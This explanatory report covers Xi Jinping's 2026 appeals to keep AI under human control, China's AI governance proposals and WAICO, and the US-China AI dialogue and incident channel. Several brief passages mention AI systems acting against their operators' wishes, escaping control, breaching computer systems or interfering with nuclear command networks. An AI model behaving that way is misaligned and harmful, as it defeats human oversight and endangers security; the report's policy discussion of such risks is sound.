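# Xi Jinping's appeals to keep AI under human control before and at the Shenzhen summit, November 2026

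## The Shenzhen summit and the statements made around it

At two meetings with Donald Trump in the autumn of 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping called for artificial intelligence (AI) to stay under human control. The first meeting was at the White House on 24 September, and the second was on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, which China hosted in Shenzhen. On 18 November Xi had asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI, and the next day the Chinese embassy in Washington issued a call for human control much like Xi's. Trump went to the summit arguing that global rules would hold the technology back.

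Chinese officials did not define "human control" in these statements. The phrase can refer to quite different worries, such as a weapon that picks its target without a person deciding, or an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer correct or stop. Knowing where Xi made each statement and who recorded it helps clarify what he was asking for.

### APEC and the meetings in Shenzhen

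The summit was the annual leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group. Its members still have no treaty obligations, decide by consensus and make commitments voluntarily, according to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. APEC's *Our members* explains that they are called "economies" rather than "countries" because they deal with one another mainly on trade. The term also makes it easier for Hong Kong and Taiwan to take part alongside China. All three joined in November 1991. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, takes part as "Chinese Taipei".

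Each year one APEC economy hosts the senior meetings and names the official who chairs the preparatory ones. China hosted for the third time in 2026, under the theme "Building an Asia-Pacific Community to Prosper Together", and APEC scheduled the leaders' meeting for 18 and 19 November. As host, Xi could steer the discussion and put forward proposals, but he could not bind other members, and under the consensus rule a single determined objector could keep a proposal out of the final text. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Beijing used the role mostly to promote regional integration and free trade, against what it calls rising protectionism.

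The leaders adopted a "Shenzhen Outlook" instead of the declaration that usually closes the meeting. According to *APEC live* (2026), Nikkei Asia's running log from the venue, the text appeared on the official website early in the evening of 19 November. An error page had replaced it by 7:58 p.m., and it was released again through Xinhua, China's state news agency, from 9:18 p.m. The APEC secretariat did not answer Nikkei Asia's request for comment.

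Xi also met Trump separately for about an hour on the sidelines. AI was one subject among many. The day before, Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that US officials had told the broadcaster CNBC the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. The mood was warm in public. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which according to Ng he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But the meeting took place amid a quarrel over US restrictions on advanced AI chips and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier over an alleged affair with a Chinese spy. Beijing denied that the woman was a spy.

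The third setting was the first meeting of Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, together. The Associated Press reported beforehand that the meeting faced questions about AI. *APEC live* summarised the four points of the resulting joint statement as more oil production, talks to reduce nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations and a warning against overreach by the International Criminal Court. None of them concerned AI. Xi's appeals on AI therefore belong to the other two settings, where he addressed the Asia-Pacific economies on 18 November and the United States on 19 November.

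### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Shenzhen was the third meeting of the year between the two presidents, and they expected to hold a fourth within a month.

| Date | Place | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Beijing | Trump's state visit of 13–15 May, with talks in the Great Hall of the People |
| 24 September | Washington | Xi's state visit, with talks at the White House |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Sidelines of the APEC leaders' meeting |
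| 14–15 December (expected) | Miami | Summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, with Trump as host |

Trump had planned to visit Beijing in early April, but the war with Iran delayed the trip until May. There the two leaders agreed to call what they were building a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi was still using in Shenzhen. The May and September meetings produced trade and investment mechanisms, an extension of the tariff truce to 10 January 2027 and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. So when Xi raised AI in November, the two governments already had some commitments on it to carry out.

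The events in and around Shenzhen ran as follows:

- **17 November:** The APEC CEO Summit, a conference of business leaders attached to the leaders' meeting, opens.
- **18 November:** Xi addresses the CEO Summit and calls for more coordination on AI and the digital economy.
- **18 November:** Xi holds separate talks with Putin.
- **18 November:** Trump lands in Shenzhen, hours after Xi's speech.
- **19 November:** Trump objects to global AI rules at the leaders' meeting.
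- **19 November:** Xi and Trump meet, and China publishes its account of the talks.
- **19 November:** Xi, Trump and Putin meet from 4:16 p.m. and issue a joint statement.
- **19 November:** The APEC leaders adopt the Shenzhen Outlook.
- **19 November:** The Chinese embassy in Washington issues its own appeal on AI.
- **20 November:** Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says on CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed on a human role in military decisions that use AI.

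### What a readout is

Most of what outsiders know about the Xi–Trump talks comes from a readout, a government's published summary of a meeting. Reporters usually hear only the opening remarks. Each government then writes its own account of the closed part, without needing the other's approval. Each is writing for its own public, so officials tend to include the points they pressed and the concessions they believe they heard, and to leave out what was awkward or of no interest at home. Two readouts of the same conversation can differ a great deal without either containing a false statement. A joint statement, like the one from the meeting with Putin, is stronger evidence of agreement because every party has to accept the text.

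The Chinese readout from Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) carried in English that evening, is selective. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about keeping energy moving through the Strait of Hormuz and denying Iran a nuclear weapon, but Xinhua's summary mentions neither subject. It does include a sentence in which Trump says the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", a point of great importance to Beijing. Chinese officials also did not mention any extension of the trade truce, which had less than two months to run.

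In Xinhua's readout, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua recorded no answer from Trump to this request. The only agreement it described between the two sides was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is close to the opposite of Xinhua's summary. Bessent described an agreement, limited it to military decisions, and counted it among the trip's achievements. Xinhua's summary has nothing about military AI. Both accounts may be accurate, since an hour of talks could have included a general appeal and a narrower understanding about weapons. But the White House appears not to have published its own readout, so Bessent's television interview is the main American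 source for what Trump accepted.

### What Xi said before the meeting and in it

Press coverage conflated several of these statements. On 18 November, shortly before Trump arrived, headlines described Xi as "pitching" AI cooperation ahead of the summit. They referred to his speech to business leaders at the CEO Summit, in which he asked the Asia-Pacific economies for closer coordination. In the passage that Stan quotes, Xi celebrates China's AI industry, with its many large models and its start-ups worth over a billion dollars. Stan's report of the speech contains no sentence about human control. The sentence that news outlets later quoted from Shenzhen comes from the next day's readout, which is Chinese officials' account of what Xi told Trump in private. The speech, by contrast, was public and has an official English translation.

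Xi had appealed for human control of AI two months before the Shenzhen summit and the speech that prompted the "pitch" headlines. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) used the phrase in its headline on 24 September, when Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House and Trump resisted curbs.

Reports give different impressions of where Trump objected to global AI regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as contrasting approaches set out "at talks in Shenzhen", which suggests a direct exchange between them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) placed Trump's remarks at the APEC leaders' meeting. If that is right, Trump was speaking to 21 economies about worldwide regulation, while the remarks by Xi that reporters contrasted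 with his were about coordination between two governments. Trump could reject global regulation and still accept coordination with China, and the agreement Bessent described the next day suggests he did something like that.

### "Super intelligence" in American usage

In Xinhua's readout, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence", while Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Since late September, "super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI, so Trump was calling for cooperation on AI in general, not a joint project to build machines smarter than people.

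Trump announced the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the new term already meant intelligence that surpasses human abilities, but could not establish whether Trump intended that meaning. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order requiring the executive branch to use the new name in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House announced the order the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, noted that the abbreviation changed but the technology and its legal definition did not. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and Trump's science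 adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

For now, SI means whatever US law already counts as AI. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) traced the definition to a section of the US code that covers any machine-based system which, for goals that humans set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This would include a program that suggests films. People in the technology industry usually write "superintelligence" as one word and mean something far more specific and still hypothetical. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that sense when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

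The two senses of "super intelligence" are easiest to confuse when the subject is control. An American promise about human control of "super intelligence" would concern the hardest problem in AI safety if the term were used in Wang's sense. Under the usage the executive order requires, the promise would also cover ordinary software and need not address that problem. Bessent followed the official usage on 20 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him on military decisions involving "SI", which here means military uses of AI in general. Washington likewise calls the AI talks that the two governments announced in September the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them a dialogue on AI.

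American usage is inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the State Department and Department of Energy websites in early December, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump has occasionally returned to the older meaning. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said of the technology on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

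## China's proposals for governing AI, from 2023 to July 2026

In October 2023 China published a set of principles for governing AI that included the clause "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The English version of the Chinese readout from the 2026 Shenzhen summit repeats the clause word for word. Between the two, China sponsored a resolution at the United Nations (UN), issued an action plan and founded an international organisation in Shanghai, where Xi also gave his fullest public speech on AI. Of these texts, only the organisation's founding agreement is a treaty.

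| Date | Text | Who would decide | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Governments by consensus, with a possible new institution under the UN | No |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | All UN members | No |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | No decision-making body of its own | No |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | A council of member states | Only those that ratify it |
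| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Governments, within a framework based on consensus | No |

### The 2023 Initiative and the phrase "under human control"

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China then sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

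The Initiative is a list of suggestions, with no deadlines or penalties. In it, China asks governments to exchange information, stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI, protect personal data and write ethical rules. It asks major countries in particular to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. It proposes making decisions by consensus, with companies and research institutes taking part as well as states. China also supports talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. The Initiative does not specify which AI systems would count as dangerous.

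The phrase about human control comes in a paragraph on testing. China first proposes to test AI systems according to how risky they are. It then says that "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build them, should make AI easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of its data, keep it under human control and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. In 2023 the responsibility fell on developers, and control was one item in a list of good engineering practices, whereas in November 2026 Xi addressed the same words to two governments.

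In Chinese the phrase is 始终处于人类控制之下, literally "always be under the control of humankind". 人类 refers to humankind as a whole and not to any particular person, so the phrase does not specify who must have control. It could be an operator with an off switch, a company or a state. The Initiative is the first of China's proposals in this series to use the phrase, but this may not be its first official use. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, written for a domestic audience, appear to contain it too.

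A related word, 可控 ("controllable"), has appeared in Chinese AI policy documents for years. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Chinese AI policy in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that "control" in these documents can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. So a Chinese official could have endorsed controllable AI in 2023 without thinking of machines that escape their operators' control.

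### From the UN resolution to Xi's speech in Shanghai

China next sponsored a resolution on access to AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. The United States, then under President Joe Biden, did not force a vote. The resolution asked states to help developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to benefit from AI, which the UN calls capacity-building. It was not binding, and human control was not its subject.

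A year later China published a broader programme at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carried the full text on 26 July. In the plan, China describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" and asks governments to cooperate on infrastructure, technical standards and safety. The plan set up no body to carry this out, but the Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day.

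Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Until then, outsiders had known his most detailed remarks on AI only through summaries of closed study sessions held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) made four proposals to other governments: to keep AI development open, to keep the technology secure and controllable, to respect different cultures and to build a common system of governance.

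In his second proposal, Xi repeated the phrase from 2023, but now as a task for states. He said they should pass laws, monitor the technology, and set up early-warning and emergency-response systems to prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American technology restrictions. The appeal for safety and the complaint about restrictions have appeared together since the 2023 Initiative.

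Near the end of the speech, Xi also called for measures "to forestall loss of control" (失控), which Arcesati takes to mean AI systems that misbehave. She noted that he had used the term in January 2026 about future technologies in general, and that the speech was his first known use of it about AI specifically. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which she thinks could show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

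Arcesati was not convinced that Chinese leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community. Those concerns include alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. A day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that took a broader view of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power in a world full of AI. If the essay reflects the leadership's thinking, Chinese leaders would also see a loss of control in a society that left too many decisions to AI, even if the AI worked as intended.

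Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, saw a change of emphasis, since Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety last or in a brief list with other topics. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, officials treated the dangers of the most capable systems as distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, she argued, China has to address those dangers if it wants to claim global leadership. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. The speech is still the best evidence that by mid-2026 Xi had technical failure in mind as well as political control, because he named loss of control separately. He did not explain how anyone would recognise a loss of control or who would have to act.

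### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only one of these proposals that has produced an institution. Xi promoted it to APEC leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech.

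The agreement describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. The ministry's summary does not mention human control or any power to inspect laboratories, approve new models or punish a member.

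Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explained that the agreement creates only a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not set out what the chairperson may do. At least two-thirds of all members must attend for the Council to decide anything. It should first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

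With 38 members, the Council would need 26 present at a session, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. No member, including China, would have a veto under this rule. Magliveras thought the article might cause some problems in the organisation's early stages. The fallback vote departs from the 2023 Initiative, in which China asked for decisions by consensus.

The first signatories of the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states. According to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. At least five of APEC's 21 economies (China, Russia, Indonesia,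 Brunei and Vietnam) had therefore signed before the Shenzhen summit.

Governments that sign the agreement must still ratify it. China's legislature did so on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. Cao and Sun (2026) reported his remarks for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo still described WAICO as being set up. He promised to turn it into a working body focused on practical cooperation with developing countries, but gave no figures for staff or budget. When Xi spoke in Shenzhen ten days later, WAICO had a treaty, a seat and a list of members, but was not yet in full operation.

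### What China asks for each time

One recurring demand in China's proposals is that the UN be the main place where governments discuss AI. When a reporter asked Guo in September 2026 whether the new US–China talks on AI would be enough of a framework for governing the technology worldwide, he said that China supports the UN as the "main channel" and is also willing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN suits China, which presents itself as an advocate for developing countries, because they hold a majority in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote.

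In 2023 China supported talks on an institution "within the United Nations framework", but WAICO, which it later founded, is independent of the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies.

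China also demands that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", in the Initiative's words. "Social system" covers China's one-party state, so the principle rules out making access to AI depend on how a country is governed. The same paragraph of the Initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI. Equal rights might mean affordable models and training for a poor country, and for China they would also mean an end to US limits on the chips it can buy.

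Help for poorer countries is the most concrete part of the programme. In Shanghai Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to give 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system, and to develop AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the League of Arab States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Outsiders can more easily check whether China keeps these promises than whether it keeps a general commitment to human control.

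Xi also asked governments to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or go through the same tests. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, attended smaller sessions at the Shanghai conference where speakers asked whether AI agents from different countries could work together, and which standards should apply. Common testing standards could define "human control" in terms that engineers can measure. Companies whose designs become the standard also have a commercial advantage in every market that adopts it.

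### The dispute over rival blocs in August 2026

In the 2023 Initiative China also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. Three years later, a leaked American letter gave China a specific case for this objection. The United States had launched Pax Silica in 2025, a coalition to secure the supply of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. It had also gathered signatures for a declaration on AI, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support light regulation, private investment and joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and they plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement does not mention China or bar signatories from joining other groups.

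In mid-August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning countries that the United States would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework (*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, 2026). The letter was meant for 35 signatories, and Lazarus (2026), in *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*, named Japan, Australia and South Korea among them. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It described membership as a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

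The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether the wording might change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The episode is therefore evidence of what American officials were considering in August, but not that they carried it out.

Kazakhstan had the most to lose from the draft letter, which would have forced it to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan was the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica and had also signed the WAICO agreement. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described it as the only country in both groups. Belonging to both linked it to American supply chains and Chinese technology. Its president, Kassym-Jomart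 Tokayev, had praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded on 19 August, rejecting "camp-based confrontation" and saying that every country has the right to choose its own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). In a blunter state media article, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, Qi and Yin (2026) called the American plan coercive and warned that it might split the industry's supply chains.

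China had the stronger argument on the narrow point of making countries choose, since only the American draft would have done so. But China has less to lose from openness. Pax Silica is about chips, models and minerals, and Lazarus described the letter as part of an effort to keep these from China. A member with close ties to Beijing could weaken that effort. WAICO offers training and cooperation, so China loses little if a member also works with Washington. China's principle also serves its interests, because an end to exclusive groups would bring it closer to the technology it lacks.

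### Vague texts and why countries sign them

Critics say these proposals are vague and serve Chinese influence. Vagueness was a problem for WAICO from the start. In July 2026 an article in Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, objected that the founding document was not public, so outsiders knew very little about the organisation's admission criteria, structure or budget. Magliveras's August analysis of the document's articles answered some of these questions but did not establish what the organisation will do. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* doubted whether the announcement would lead to concrete projects.

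Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China described WAICO in the DigiChina forum as China's bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI products. Chinese companies give away many of their models, and Schaefer thought the models' popularity gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Training places and weather systems could have the same effect, since officials who learn on Chinese tools may later buy them.

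Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would keep its promises when they conflict with its politics. Xi had said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's language model on those grounds. Taiwan is developing the model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models.

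Yet Costigan and Schaefer both thought the offer might succeed. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory, and Costigan thought China's offers to protect developing countries from being shut out of the AI economy probably matter more to leaders there. Schaefer added that many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write. CEIAS pointed to confusing and fast-changing American policy, including brief export licences for foreign access to models from the US company Anthropic, which could make China look like the steadier partner.

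The agreement's vague aims have helped China gain members. Brazil, Iran, Vietnam and Georgia have very different governments and alliances, but all four could sign it. A precise definition of human control, with tests and limits on what developers may build, would have given each of them something to object to and would also have restricted Chinese companies. However, China's texts give members little to enforce.

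Schaefer wrote in July that she would not believe WAICO was gaining real support until a broader range of countries joined. Membership has since grown from 29 to 38, and the new members include Vietnam, Brunei and Georgia. But in August Kazakhstan was still the only known member of the American-led group to have joined WAICO.

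## The White House talks of September 2026 and their follow-up

While the State Department was drafting its August letter against joining rival AI groups, Washington and Beijing were already preparing for talks on AI. The talks led the two governments to announce, at the end of Xi's state visit in September, that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These were the only AI arrangements the Trump administration and Beijing announced before the Shenzhen summit.

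### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Beijing in May. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters after the visit that they had decided to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Bessent had confirmed it informally. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

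A group of American and Chinese security experts whose work helps inform the official discussions also wanted the two governments to plan for emergencies. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described their fear that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, which could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

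Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. The bank lent them the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

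*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, though Beijing had pressed for changes to them more consistently than for anything else. Earlier in the month, Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. They planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

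Chinese officials did not respond to the proposal in public. Li called the talks "not bad", and Xinhua listed AI among the subjects without mentioning an alert system. On 24 September, however, the commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing, at least, counted the meeting at the bank as the first, which explains why both governments soon afterwards announced a date for the "next" exchange.

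Economic and trade officials were in charge. All four of the senior officials named in reports of the meeting work in those areas. Their involvement gave the subject powerful sponsors and a place in a series of meetings that both governments wanted to continue. But an alert about a runaway AI system would probably concern cybersecurity agencies or the armed forces, which these officials do not run.

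### What Xi and Trump said about control

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and together prevent its "misuse and abuse". He also said that "AI must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quoted both passages from China's readout. In November, Xi asked that the two countries ensure AI is kept under human control.

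Lonergan thought that sentence echoed the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two are similar, but the 2024 agreement covered only nuclear decisions. Xi's September sentence had no such limit and is closer to the general wording China had used since its 2023 Initiative.

Trump approached AI mainly as a race. In the weeks before the visit, he had said that slowing development would help China catch up, and that "whoever wins AI wins". At the September meeting, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration was also under pressure to be more cautious. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) described a stream of news since July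 about advanced AI models breaching computer systems, and a call from the AI company Anthropic, endorsed by the heads of other AI companies, to slow development. The administration responded by criticising AI developers for "doomerism", the belief that AI is likely enough to cause human extinction to be a serious concern.

Trump could accept an alert system without giving up this position, because the American proposal would not require any company to delay a model, submit it for inspection or build it differently. Lonergan likewise said that the arrangements as a whole would not restrain innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them.

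### The two outcome texts

Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September with no sign of a written agreement on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from that day for the Institute for Security and Technology, reported that the summit had closed without a formal agreement. Late that evening the White House released its list of results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

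| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
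| Agreed name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | None given |

The passages on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. The two teams probably settled the English wording together before each government published it. This makes the September texts better evidence of agreement than the Chinese readout from Shenzhen.

The White House's "by" and China's "in" differ only slightly. An exchange in October would have satisfied only the White House's wording, while one in November would satisfy China's and, on an ordinary reading, the White House's too. Neither government seems to have announced a meeting in October, so in practice both texts referred to November.

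The White House said the two countries had already "established" the dialogue. But both governments said they "agree to establish" the channel, so in September they had only promised to create it.

China's list has eight items, and AI is the seventh, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. None of the items mentions human control. Xi's sentence on the subject appears only in China's readout of the talks, which records what he said to Trump, and there is no sign that Trump agreed to it. Below the list, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel, although the most dangerous AI incident would be one that looked like a military attack.

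### One dialogue under two names

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and other news reports described this as a joint decision. But China's foreign ministry wrote "AI" throughout its own list, and *Urgent* (2026), a Xinhua bulletin published the same afternoon, also used "AI". Beijing later said that it respects the American choice of name, which was a polite way to avoid arguing about the name without committing China to using it.

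For now, the two names cover the same thing. That could change if Congress adopts the new definition that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has to draft. If the definition covered only the most advanced systems, the United States might not have to report an incident with an ordinary program, even if China considered the incident reportable.

Kratsios wanted another limit on the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quoted him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology. China, by contrast, presents its talks with Washington as an addition to work at the UN. The two governments could still exchange warnings, but they would disagree if China proposed extending the channel to other countries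 or turning its procedures into international rules.

### How it differs from the Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had tried a dialogue on AI once before, under Biden. He and Xi agreed to it in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the US National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

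In 2026 the governments went further on paper, setting a month for the next exchange and agreeing to build a practical device. Trade and finance officials also took over from diplomats. Greer kept chip controls out of the New York talks, which avoided part of the quarrel that had taken up time in Geneva. However, the new talks may not last, since the Geneva talks also began with a promise from both leaders and produced only one meeting.

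### What an incident channel would have to specify

Governments have built this kind of channel before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that exchange messages over a secure link at any hour. Commentators often cite them as a model for AI. Their usefulness depends on precise rules about what to send. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side must notify the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile and give the planned date, launch area and impact area. An officer who receives such a message does not have to guess whether an attack has begun.

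An AI channel would first need a definition of an incident. Bessent spoke in New York of events that could affect national security, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents, but neither description sets a threshold. Stan noted that the White House did not define the term, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would notify the other of.

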